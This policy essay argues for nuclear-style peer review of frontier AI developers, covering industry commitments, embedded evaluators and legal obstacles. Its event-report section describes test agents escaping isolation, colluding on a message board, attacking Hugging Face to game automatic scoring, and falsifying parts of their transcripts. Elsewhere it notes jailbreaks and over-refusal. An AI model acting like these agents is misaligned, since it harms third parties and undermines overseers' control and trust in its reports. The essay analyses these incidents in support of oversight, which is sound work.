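The developers' firmest commitment is to build mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations within their control, during training and internal use as well as after release. Internal use matters because a dangerous model can do harm before any customer has access to it. But a developer cannot shut down an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, once it is running on other people's computers. For open-weight models, the signatories only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove safeguards.

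Developers also commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their commitment on outside testing is much weaker: they will support independent evaluation where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already lets a few outsiders test its models could reasonably claim to be complying without changing anything, and one that allows no outside testing could argue that it wasn't appropriate in its case.

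The signatories agree to publish evaluation results in a standard format, apart from sensitive findings, and to create a public repository for them. This would be more open than WANO, which keeps its reviews secret to encourage candour. AI developers who had to publish might be tempted to classify embarrassing results as sensitive. But test results are easier to publish than interviews with staff, because they concern a model's behaviour rather than a colleague's mistakes.

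In the declaration, the signatories mostly agree to continue discussing incidents. They recognise the value of common incident categories and timely warnings, including warnings between companies, and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". WANO's founders had already gone further in 1989, when they agreed to exchange details of incidents. Until AI developers settle what counts as a reportable incident and who receives the report, a company can easily decide that its own incidents don't qualify.

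#### Who would check

The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This could become a real check in countries with a capable authority and clear standards, but it requires little of signatories elsewhere.

The declaration contains no penalty for breaking a commitment. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacked enforcement power, and The Next Web noted that the signatories had not agreed on shared limits on risk. BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, said it was unclear how the commitments would be enforced, or how much they could achieve without the United States and China.

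These criticisms are fair, but WANO's charter had no known penalties either, and WANO became useful because it later built a database, a review method and four staffed offices. The Paris Call has no staff or office. It says the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an existing network of government bodies, could help make evaluations comparable across countries. If that network or another body takes on the repository and the incident reports, the declaration could lead to something lasting, but otherwise its signatories will mostly depend on one another's goodwill.

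### China's own commitments

Chinese developers have made similar promises at home. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close ties to the Chinese government, published its AI Safety Commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about what their models can do.

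The Chinese commitments share much with the Seoul commitments, which suggests that Chinese and Western developers could agree on at least the basic parts of a common standard. The Seoul signatories went further in one important respect, by promising to say in advance what level of risk would make them stop. The Chinese commitments bring DeepSeek and Alibaba, neither of which signed in Seoul, into a safety agreement. But all the original signatories are Chinese, so the agreement creates no new contact between engineers at DeepSeek and those at Anthropic or Mistral.

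### Links between governments

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and governments signed the founding agreement in July 2026. China presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help poorer countries benefit from AI. Its members are states, so it is closer to the IAEA than to WANO. It could publish standards or offer reviews to governments that want them, but it could send people into a company only if the developer consented or its government ordered it.

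The United States and China have agreed to talk directly about AI incidents. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for such incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel was not yet operating in mid-November.

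Such a channel could be valuable in an emergency. If an AI agent from one country started attacking computers in the other, officials could explain that it was an accident before anyone treated it as deliberate. The channel would do much less to help developers learn from one another, because a company would first have to tell its own government about the incident, and the government would then have to decide what to tell a rival. A hotline between capitals would not have uncovered the loss of power that the manager at Kori hid from his own headquarters. WANO's event reports also cover faults that nearly caused an accident, and few governments would use an emergency line for those.

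Singapore has proposed a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. It is still only a proposal, but it might suit the less urgent cases better, depending on who takes part and whether developers can report in confidence. Other governments want to go further, and on 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, Stan reported.

### Developers from all three regions

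Of these arrangements, only the Seoul commitments have signatories from the United States, China and Europe. They also do the least to connect the companies in practice, because the companies signed the same text but did not set up an office or a regular exchange between their staff. The Paris Call connects American and European developers. Its terms would also allow a Chinese company to join, but none had signed at the launch.

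None of these arrangements sends one developer's staff to review another developer's company. American developers have come closest. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, but they arranged this between themselves rather than through any of the bodies described here.

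## What would a peer review of an AI developer examine?

A peer review of an AI developer would examine how the company does its safety work, much as WANO's reviewers examine how people run a plant rather than the reactor's design. Reviewers could check how staff test a new model, what they do when a test goes wrong and who has the authority to stop it. They wouldn't need a copy of the model or its training recipe. There is no public record of a developer letting a competitor's staff conduct such a review, but outsiders have done parts of one since 2025.

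Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before outsiders can test it, and many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

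### From the plant to the lab

Most stages of a nuclear review have a fairly direct equivalent at an AI developer. The right-hand column is only a proposal, because the AI industry has not agreed on a review procedure.

| Nuclear stage | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Written standard | Objectives for testing, security and decision-making, starting from the company's own safety framework |
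| Review team | Ten to fifteen people from other developers, outside evaluators and industries with similar security problems |
| Advance documents | Test plans, past risk assessments, a log of incidents and a self-assessment |
| Two weeks on site | Watching staff prepare and run tests, interviewing them and tracing past decisions through the records |
| Simulator session | A drill in which a staged alert arrives and the staff on duty decide whether to stop a run |
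| Area for improvement | A pattern of facts, with its likely causes and possible consequences |
| Exit meeting | A meeting with the chief executive and the board's safety committee |
| Follow-up visit | A return after about six months instead of two years |
| Event reports and indicators | Shared incident reports, and quarterly figures such as the share of test runs with monitoring |

Reviewers would turn observations into findings in the same way. Suppose one reviewer finds that a manager signed a risk assessment two days after the model's release. Another hears that the testers had four days to do work they had planned for three weeks, and a third finds a test that failed halfway and nobody repeated. Each might have an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that the release date determines how much testing the company does. The team would write up that problem instead of three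 separate lapses.

A drill is the nearest substitute for a nuclear plant's control room simulator. Reviewers could arrange a realistic false alert on a Sunday evening and time how long it takes someone to pause the training run.

### An event report on the Hugging Face incident

Developers could start with event reports, because a company can write one without giving outsiders access. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 makes a good worked example because there are two detailed accounts of it: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another safety research group. A nuclear-style report on the incident might read as follows.

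#### Event

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems, to help decide which safeguards they needed. Each agent, a copy of a model that takes actions on its own, was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many agents got around both restrictions. About 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that obtained some private data and login credentials. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were mainly looking for ways to trick the test's automatic scoring.

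Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its agents the next day.

#### Contributing weaknesses

- Early warnings did not reach the right people. An internal team had noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how serious this was, and testing resumed after engineers had repaired the faults they knew about.
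- The models under test had weaker safeguards than the ones OpenAI sells. OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure during this test more than 100 times less likely.
- OpenAI checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble during many of its training runs, but not during these tests.
- Agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.
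- Training had rewarded some cheating. Elaborate attempts to cheat became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training reinforced them.

#### Questions for every other developer

1. Which tests and training runs have no monitoring at present, and who accepted that?
2. When did an employee last report unexpected behaviour by a model, and how long did it take to reach someone with the power to stop the work?
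3. How many tasks in each test has no model ever solved, and can an agent report a broken task without losing marks?
4. Which safeguards do customers' models have that models under test lack?
5. After a security problem, who has to agree that testing can resume, and do they see earlier reports of similar behaviour?
6. If the company's agents attacked someone else's systems, would the company find out before the victim did?

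WANO would send these questions to every member and ask for answers, as it did after Fukushima. No organisation does this for AI developers, although they have good reason to want it. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models also reached the internet from supposedly sealed tests and got into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. There may be many more incidents to learn from. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is an allegation, and the companies' legal exposure could make them less willing to write such reports.

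OpenAI itself reported most of the weaknesses in the example. The company says the monitoring it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but a monitor is easier to design after an incident than before one, and the outside investigators did not check how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

### What the outside investigators could see

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They and the company agreed in advance on seven questions, including what the agents did, how the agents reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. The agreement excluded the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repairs. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

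The investigators interviewed nine researchers and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. At first OpenAI provided only about 285, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators reported that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set. A peer review team should also expect to report gaps in the data, since a host's first sample may leave out a lot even when no one means to mislead.

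METR still had less access than it thinks an investigation needs. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, search the training data and interview staff. METR could interview staff, but OpenAI had restricted access to the main model. The agreement also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, which OpenAI studied itself.

The transcripts were too long for the investigators to analyse without AI agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only as small experiments. Nuclear reviewers don't have this problem, because a reactor can't alter its own logs, although a manager may.

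OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stated at the start of the report that it had marked every omission important to its conclusions. It also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. WANO's reviewers face a similar temptation to go easy on colleagues who may later review them, but they don't publicly disclose it.

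### Six things to examine

A first peer review could cover six subjects. Reviewers could learn a good deal about each by talking to people, reading records and watching demonstrations, without access to the company's training methods or model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

Reviewers would naturally start with the company's safety framework. They would pick a recent model and ask for the dated test results, the name of whoever approved the release and any objections that staff raised at the time. They could then check whether the company had done things in the order it promised. METR (2026) did something similar, working from written material, when it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's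 evidence included five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Reviewers could also sit with the staff who test for dangerous capabilities. A model can look harmless because the testers gave it poor tools or stopped too early, so reviewers would ask how hard the testers had tried to get the model to perform well. They would also ask whether the testers had used the final version or an earlier one. Reviewers could study a test's design and scores without reading the most hazardous questions, such as those on biological weapons. Transluce, an independent evaluator, agreed in November to a narrower check of this kind. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

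To check that test environments are isolated, reviewers would want a diagram of everything a supposedly sealed test can connect to, and evidence that someone had recently tried to break out. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A competitor's engineer shouldn't carry out such an attack, but could read a summary of the results and check that Anthropic had fixed the vulnerabilities.

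Reviewers could examine how a developer protects its model weights without opening the files. They could ask how many people can copy the weights, watch an employee request access, and check that the last ten people to leave the company lost their access. A list of weak points would help a thief, however. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material on site to only some members of a team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Nuclear insurers already read INPO's ratings under similar conditions.

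Reviewers could examine incident response by choosing several alerts from the log, including one that staff had dismissed, and tracing each from the first sighting to the final decision. Reviewers who did this at OpenAI in June 2026 might have found what the internal team had seen in late May.

Finally, reviewers could interview an engineer, a night-shift manager and an executive separately about who may stop a training run, and compare their answers. OpenAI has set clearer rules on this since the incident. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A drill would show whether responders follow this rule when a pause is expensive.

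### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models alongside two of its own. In the largest part, an AI agent held thousands of simulated conversations with the models in unusual or tempting situations. A Claude model scored the conversations, and researchers reviewed some by hand.

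Overall, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. All the models except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The models were weaker than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. In tests of whether they would invent facts, they declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided some errors but made them less useful.

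Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI learned how the other did its safety work. Each tested models that the other already sold, through the same API that ordinary software developers use, though each relaxed some safety filters for the other. Anthropic did not use the OpenAI models' private reasoning in its tests. The exercise was closer to product testing than to a WANO peer review, in which reviewers visit the plant.

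The exercise did resemble peer review in one important way, because the reviewers also learned from it. Bowman and colleagues said the work had improved Anthropic's own testing tools, and that OpenAI's results had taught them about the limitations of Anthropic's models. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, much as a plant's managers can correct a review team's facts. But they used different tests, and both warned against precise comparisons. OpenAI concluded that more standardised tests would make the exercise easier to repeat.

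METR came closer to a common procedure in early 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. So four competitors have accepted the same outside reviewer, although METR isn't a competitor and all four companies are American.

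### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has made more progress on this so far.

Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture was a questionable choice as an independent reviewer because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

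METR followed in October. Six of its staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR may object to these publicly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish its risk assessments.

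Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. An intermediate level of access would let evaluators see more and publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will review internal tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

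Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said OpenAI's programme did not meet Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

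The rule about conversations is a serious weakness because WANO's reviews depend on staff being able to speak freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and reviewers would learn little from interviewing frightened employees, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

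These evaluators stay much longer than a WANO team and can publish more. But they don't return to jobs at another developer with better ideas about how to run tests. METR has worked with several companies and could spread good practice among them, as far as its confidentiality agreements allow.

### How much confidence a review can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers should trust an audit of a developer:

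- **AAL-1** is the best that the industry does today. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak about one particular system. The paper recommends this as the minimum for all frontier developers.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at risks across the whole company. The paper sets it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
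- **AAL-3** takes fewer of the company's assurances for granted and covers more of its systems and procedures. It is not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions. It is not yet feasible either.

The 2025 exercise would probably rank no higher than AAL-1, because each company saw little more than the other's public models. METR's work inside Anthropic looks like an attempt at AAL-2, though METR hasn't yet published what it found.

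On the same scale, a WANO review of a nuclear plant would probably rate about AAL-2. Its teams see confidential records, interview staff and examine the whole organisation, but a determined manager could still hide an event, as one did at Kori. A peer review of AI developers could therefore be useful long before AAL-3 is possible. It would suit companies that want to find their own mistakes, but it would not be enough for a government that suspected a foreign developer of lying.

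The paper also recommends giving the full report to the company's board and executives and a summary to the public. This would be more open than WANO but still let reviewers be blunt in private.

### Where the comparison weakens

AI developers have no settled standards of good practice, and no existing review method to borrow as WANO could borrow INPO's. Reviewers could begin by checking whether each company keeps its own promises. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims first, then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. METR has already identified many elements that developers' safety frameworks share, and event reports would add to the list. For example, few reviewers would now accept an unmonitored cyber test of a powerful model.

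This reply is only partly convincing, because a company with a vague framework could pass easily and reviewers would have to fill the gaps with their own opinions. Wahlström and colleagues saw that problem even in the nuclear industry, where the standards were much more mature.

AI systems also change far faster than reactors. A nuclear plant may run the same reactor for 40 years, while a developer can replace its best model within months. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A review of OpenAI in June 2026, for instance, would have described monitoring rules that the company changed by the end of August.

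Because AI models change quickly, a peer review should concentrate on what changes more slowly. The people in charge, their willingness to hear bad news and the pressure to meet a release date can all outlast several models. The paper recommends occasional deep reviews of governance and safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. WANO's practice supports this approach, since it already combines full reviews with quarterly data for much the same reason.

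The shortage of reviewers is the most awkward difference. Many of the people who understand how to build a frontier model work for direct competitors, and CNBC counted only a handful of small independent groups. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

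A comparison of working days supports him less than one might expect. A WANO team of 26 working for ten days puts in 260 working days on site. The three Hugging Face investigators put in 18, but Apollo's six people at OpenAI would put in about 500 if they worked there full-time for four months. Outside groups can therefore match the effort of a nuclear review at one or two companies, but they would struggle to do so regularly at ten.

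People who can't train a frontier model could still do much of the review. A security manager from a bank can check who has access to the weights, and an airline's incident investigator can trace how a warning was ignored. Wahlström and colleagues suggested adding similar outsiders to nuclear review teams. For the work that does require experience with frontier models, Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors, letting small groups combine their expertise, and requiring people to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor.

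They also want auditors to be free from commercial influence, which would exclude a competitor's current employees. WANO took the opposite approach to encourage trust and shared learning. A mixed team might be a reasonable compromise. Independent evaluators would lead it and handle anything commercially sensitive, while engineers from other developers would examine subjects such as incident response, which a company can explain to a rival without revealing how it builds its models.

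## What stands between US, Chinese and European developers and a common review body?

No American, Chinese or European law flatly bans AI developers from reviewing one another's safety procedures. But several laws limit what a foreign reviewer may see or take home, and in June 2026 the US government tightened those limits overnight for one company. Developers also have a commercial reason to stay out, since they sell to the same customers worldwide. These problems are smaller if reviewers look only at procedures, and smaller still if companies only exchange incident reports.

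### Competition law

Rivals who meet regularly to discuss their work can end up fixing prices or agreeing to hold back products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements between companies, including those that limit technical development. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also bans agreements between competitors to restrict the development of new technology.

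Talking about safety doesn't break these laws by itself, but reviewers might also learn commercially sensitive information. A reviewer who asks why a team had only four days to test a model may learn a rival's release date. A reviewer who reads test logs may be able to work out how much computing power the company has. An agreement that all members will delay a dangerous model carries more legal risk, because it directly limits what customers can buy.

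US, EU and Chinese competition law all leave room for useful cooperation. American courts treat price-fixing as automatically illegal, but they usually weigh the good and bad effects of information exchanges. EU and Chinese law exempt some agreements that promote technical progress, if consumers share the benefit and competition survives.

Competition law is probably the easiest of the barriers to overcome. Developers could agree in advance that reviewers won't discuss prices, customers, release dates or chip purchases, and let independent staff handle any sensitive figures. They could also ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter saying whether the department currently intends to challenge their plan. A body that makes recommendations and leaves each company to decide alone would be easier to defend than one that orders its members to pause. The body would also need to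 admit any qualified developer on fair terms, or Cohere's complaint about a "cartel" would become harder to dismiss.

### American export controls

Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export, known as a "deemed export", even if both people are in the United States.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving them to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was needed. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of export controls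 on a particular frontier model. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company switched the models off for everyone.

*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the government lifted the controls about eighteen days later. The order treated citizens of allies and rivals alike, so if a French engineer had been testing either model at Anthropic as part of a peer review, the review would have stopped that Friday.

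In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped its general control on model weights. The control was part of a Biden administration rule that BIS had already said it would not enforce, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. So there is now no standing licence requirement specifically for weights, but the June letter is a precedent for imposing one on a single company without warning.

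The same November rule is much stricter about chips. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop foreign companies from getting around the existing limits by renting American chips in third countries. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a company based in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 rates at about 15,800 on that measure, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than frontier developers use. A Chinese developer that rents computing abroad would therefore have a strong reason to keep an American reviewer from learning where it trains its models.

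The United States also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers security risks. American companies need a licence to send them goods, software or technology, and officials usually refuse. Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments, has been on the list since January 2025. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek the same year, but the administration held off to avoid angering Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026).

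In late November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven companies from South-East Asia to its trade blacklist, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Officials will review licence applications for them under a "presumption of denial", according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Alibaba told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips, and promised to fight the listing in court (*Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry objects to the list as a whole. Its spokesperson Lin Jian said in June that the United States was overstretching national security to contain Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

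An American engineer may meet staff from a company on the US Entity List and discuss public material. The legal risk begins when the engineer shares technical information that isn't public. A written exemption would solve this better than case-by-case licences. In September 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security let American companies share some less sensitive technology with listed companies for joint work on technical standards, because it feared that Americans were withdrawing from standards bodies that included Huawei. Developers could ask for a similar exemption that named the subjects a safety review may cover. Until they had one, the review body would have to work from published material or text that each company's lawyers had cleared.

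### Chinese rules on data and state secrets

Chinese law restricts what a developer may show foreigners in several overlapping ways:

- **The Data Security Law** (2021) forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. It also provides for controls on sending "important data" abroad, which generally requires a government security assessment.
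- **The Law on Guarding State Secrets**, revised in 2024, counts some scientific and technological information as secret and bans passing it to foreigners without approval.
- **The Counter-Espionage Law**, revised in 2023, covers documents and data "related to national security and interests", as well as formal state secrets.

A private review body isn't a foreign court, and most records of a company's safety tests are probably not state secrets. Since March 2024, companies have been allowed to assume that their data aren't "important" unless the authorities have said they are. But an employee at DeepSeek can't be certain how a Chinese official would classify a log of failed cyberattack tests. If the official took a strict view, a foreign reviewer who had taken notes on the log could be in personal danger, so the safe choice for both the employee and the reviewer is not to open it.

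The Chinese government could remove much of this uncertainty by approving a review in advance, as it did when it invited an IAEA team to the San'ao nuclear plant. For an AI review, visitors could read records on the company's own computers and take no files away. Chinese officials could check the written findings before the findings left the country. Officials might remove embarrassing findings along with sensitive ones, so the report should mark each omission, as METR did after investigating OpenAI.

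China's leaders have some reason to agree to a common review body. President Xi said in a speech that AI should be a "public good for the international community", as reported in Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. But he was arguing for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which governments run and which China has since set up in Shanghai. He may prefer to send any review through WAICO rather than approve a private association led by American companies.

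### Trade secrets and copied models

American, European and Chinese law protect a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that showed its training methods to visitors without a confidentiality agreement could lose that protection. An agreement fixes the legal problem but gives little practical protection, because the developer might have to sue in the reviewer's home country, and no court can undo the disclosure once a competitor knows how a model was trained.

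American developers accuse Chinese ones of copying their models. Anthropic said in 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs had run a campaign to improve their own models by illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI also warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models. The usual method, distillation, is to train one model on another's answers to a large number of questions.

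These accusations would make it embarrassing for Anthropic to invite a DeepSeek engineer into its offices. But copying a model this way requires only access to the product, so keeping Chinese reviewers out would not stop it. A company that sells its model to the public probably reveals more through the model's answers than it would by showing a visitor how it handles incidents.

Competitors should not see Anthropic's defences against copying, along with its training data, model design and weights. If a reviewer learned which patterns of use trigger the company's alarms, the next copying campaign could avoid them. Independent evaluators could check the defences instead.

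### Fear that reviewers serve an intelligence service

China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese reviewer could sincerely promise confidentiality and still have to break the promise. American and European reviewers may also receive legal orders to hand over information, or may volunteer it.

Chinese developers have reason to worry that American reviewers could become witnesses in export control cases. A US State Department official has accused DeepSeek of trying to obtain advanced chips illegally through shell companies in South-East Asia, and an American engineer on a review visit might notice such chips in a server room.

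Suspicion was unusually high in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a scandal over spying allegations that involved a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later and said his return posed no risk to national security. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the spying allegation "purely unsubstantiated", according to Global Times. Whether or not the allegation was true, few American executives would have wanted to be seen hosting a team from Alibaba that month.

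Background checks can't solve this, because a reviewer with a clean record may still come under pressure after returning home. It is safer to assume that a reviewer's government will hear everything, and to show only what the host is willing to let it learn. Governments have cooperated on that basis before under the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over rivals' territory to observe military sites, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft first. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use the treaty as an example of checking a claim without revealing much else. But both main rivals have since left the treaty, the United States in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

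For AI, the equivalent of a certified sensor would be an agreed list of questions and records, with reviewers reading the records on the host's computers. A nervous host might also want a security officer in every interview to protect its secrets. This would spoil much of the review, since engineers are unlikely to criticise their managers in front of a security officer.

### Openly released models

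DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have all released open-weight models. If a review found a weakness in one of these models, the developer could fix it only in the next version, whereas a nuclear operator can repair the plant that WANO reviewed.

Open models face fairly light legal restrictions. American export controls generally don't cover published information, and the EU's AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. Outsiders can also test an open model without asking permission, which makes its developer easier to review from abroad than a company that keeps its weights secret. But they can learn little from the model about who approved its release or what staff knew at the time.

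Americans have a growing interest in the answers. According to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*, a newsletter, Chinese models accounted for about 11% of American firms' use of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, before February 2026. That has since risen to a weekly share of more than 30%, with a peak of 46%. OpenRouter attracts customers who like to switch between models, so the share in the wider economy is probably lower.

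American companies disagree about whether open release is acceptable. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity signed a letter in July defending it, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter restrictions on Chinese models. A common review body would do better to examine how carefully each company made its decision than to take a side. Reviewers could ask whether testers had tried to remove the model's safeguards, as users will, and what the model could do afterwards. They could ask this of developers in Hangzhou or Paris without seeing anything that the developers weren't about to publish.

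### Pax Silica

The United States launched the Pax Silica coalition in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and other things needed for AI. On 15 November 2026 ten of its members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text, which calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

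The signatories declare that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared task. They define sensitive technologies to include goods, software and "knowledge" whose theft or unauthorised transfer could help "hostile actors" or endanger security. They also plan working groups, including a proposed one on security and resilience.

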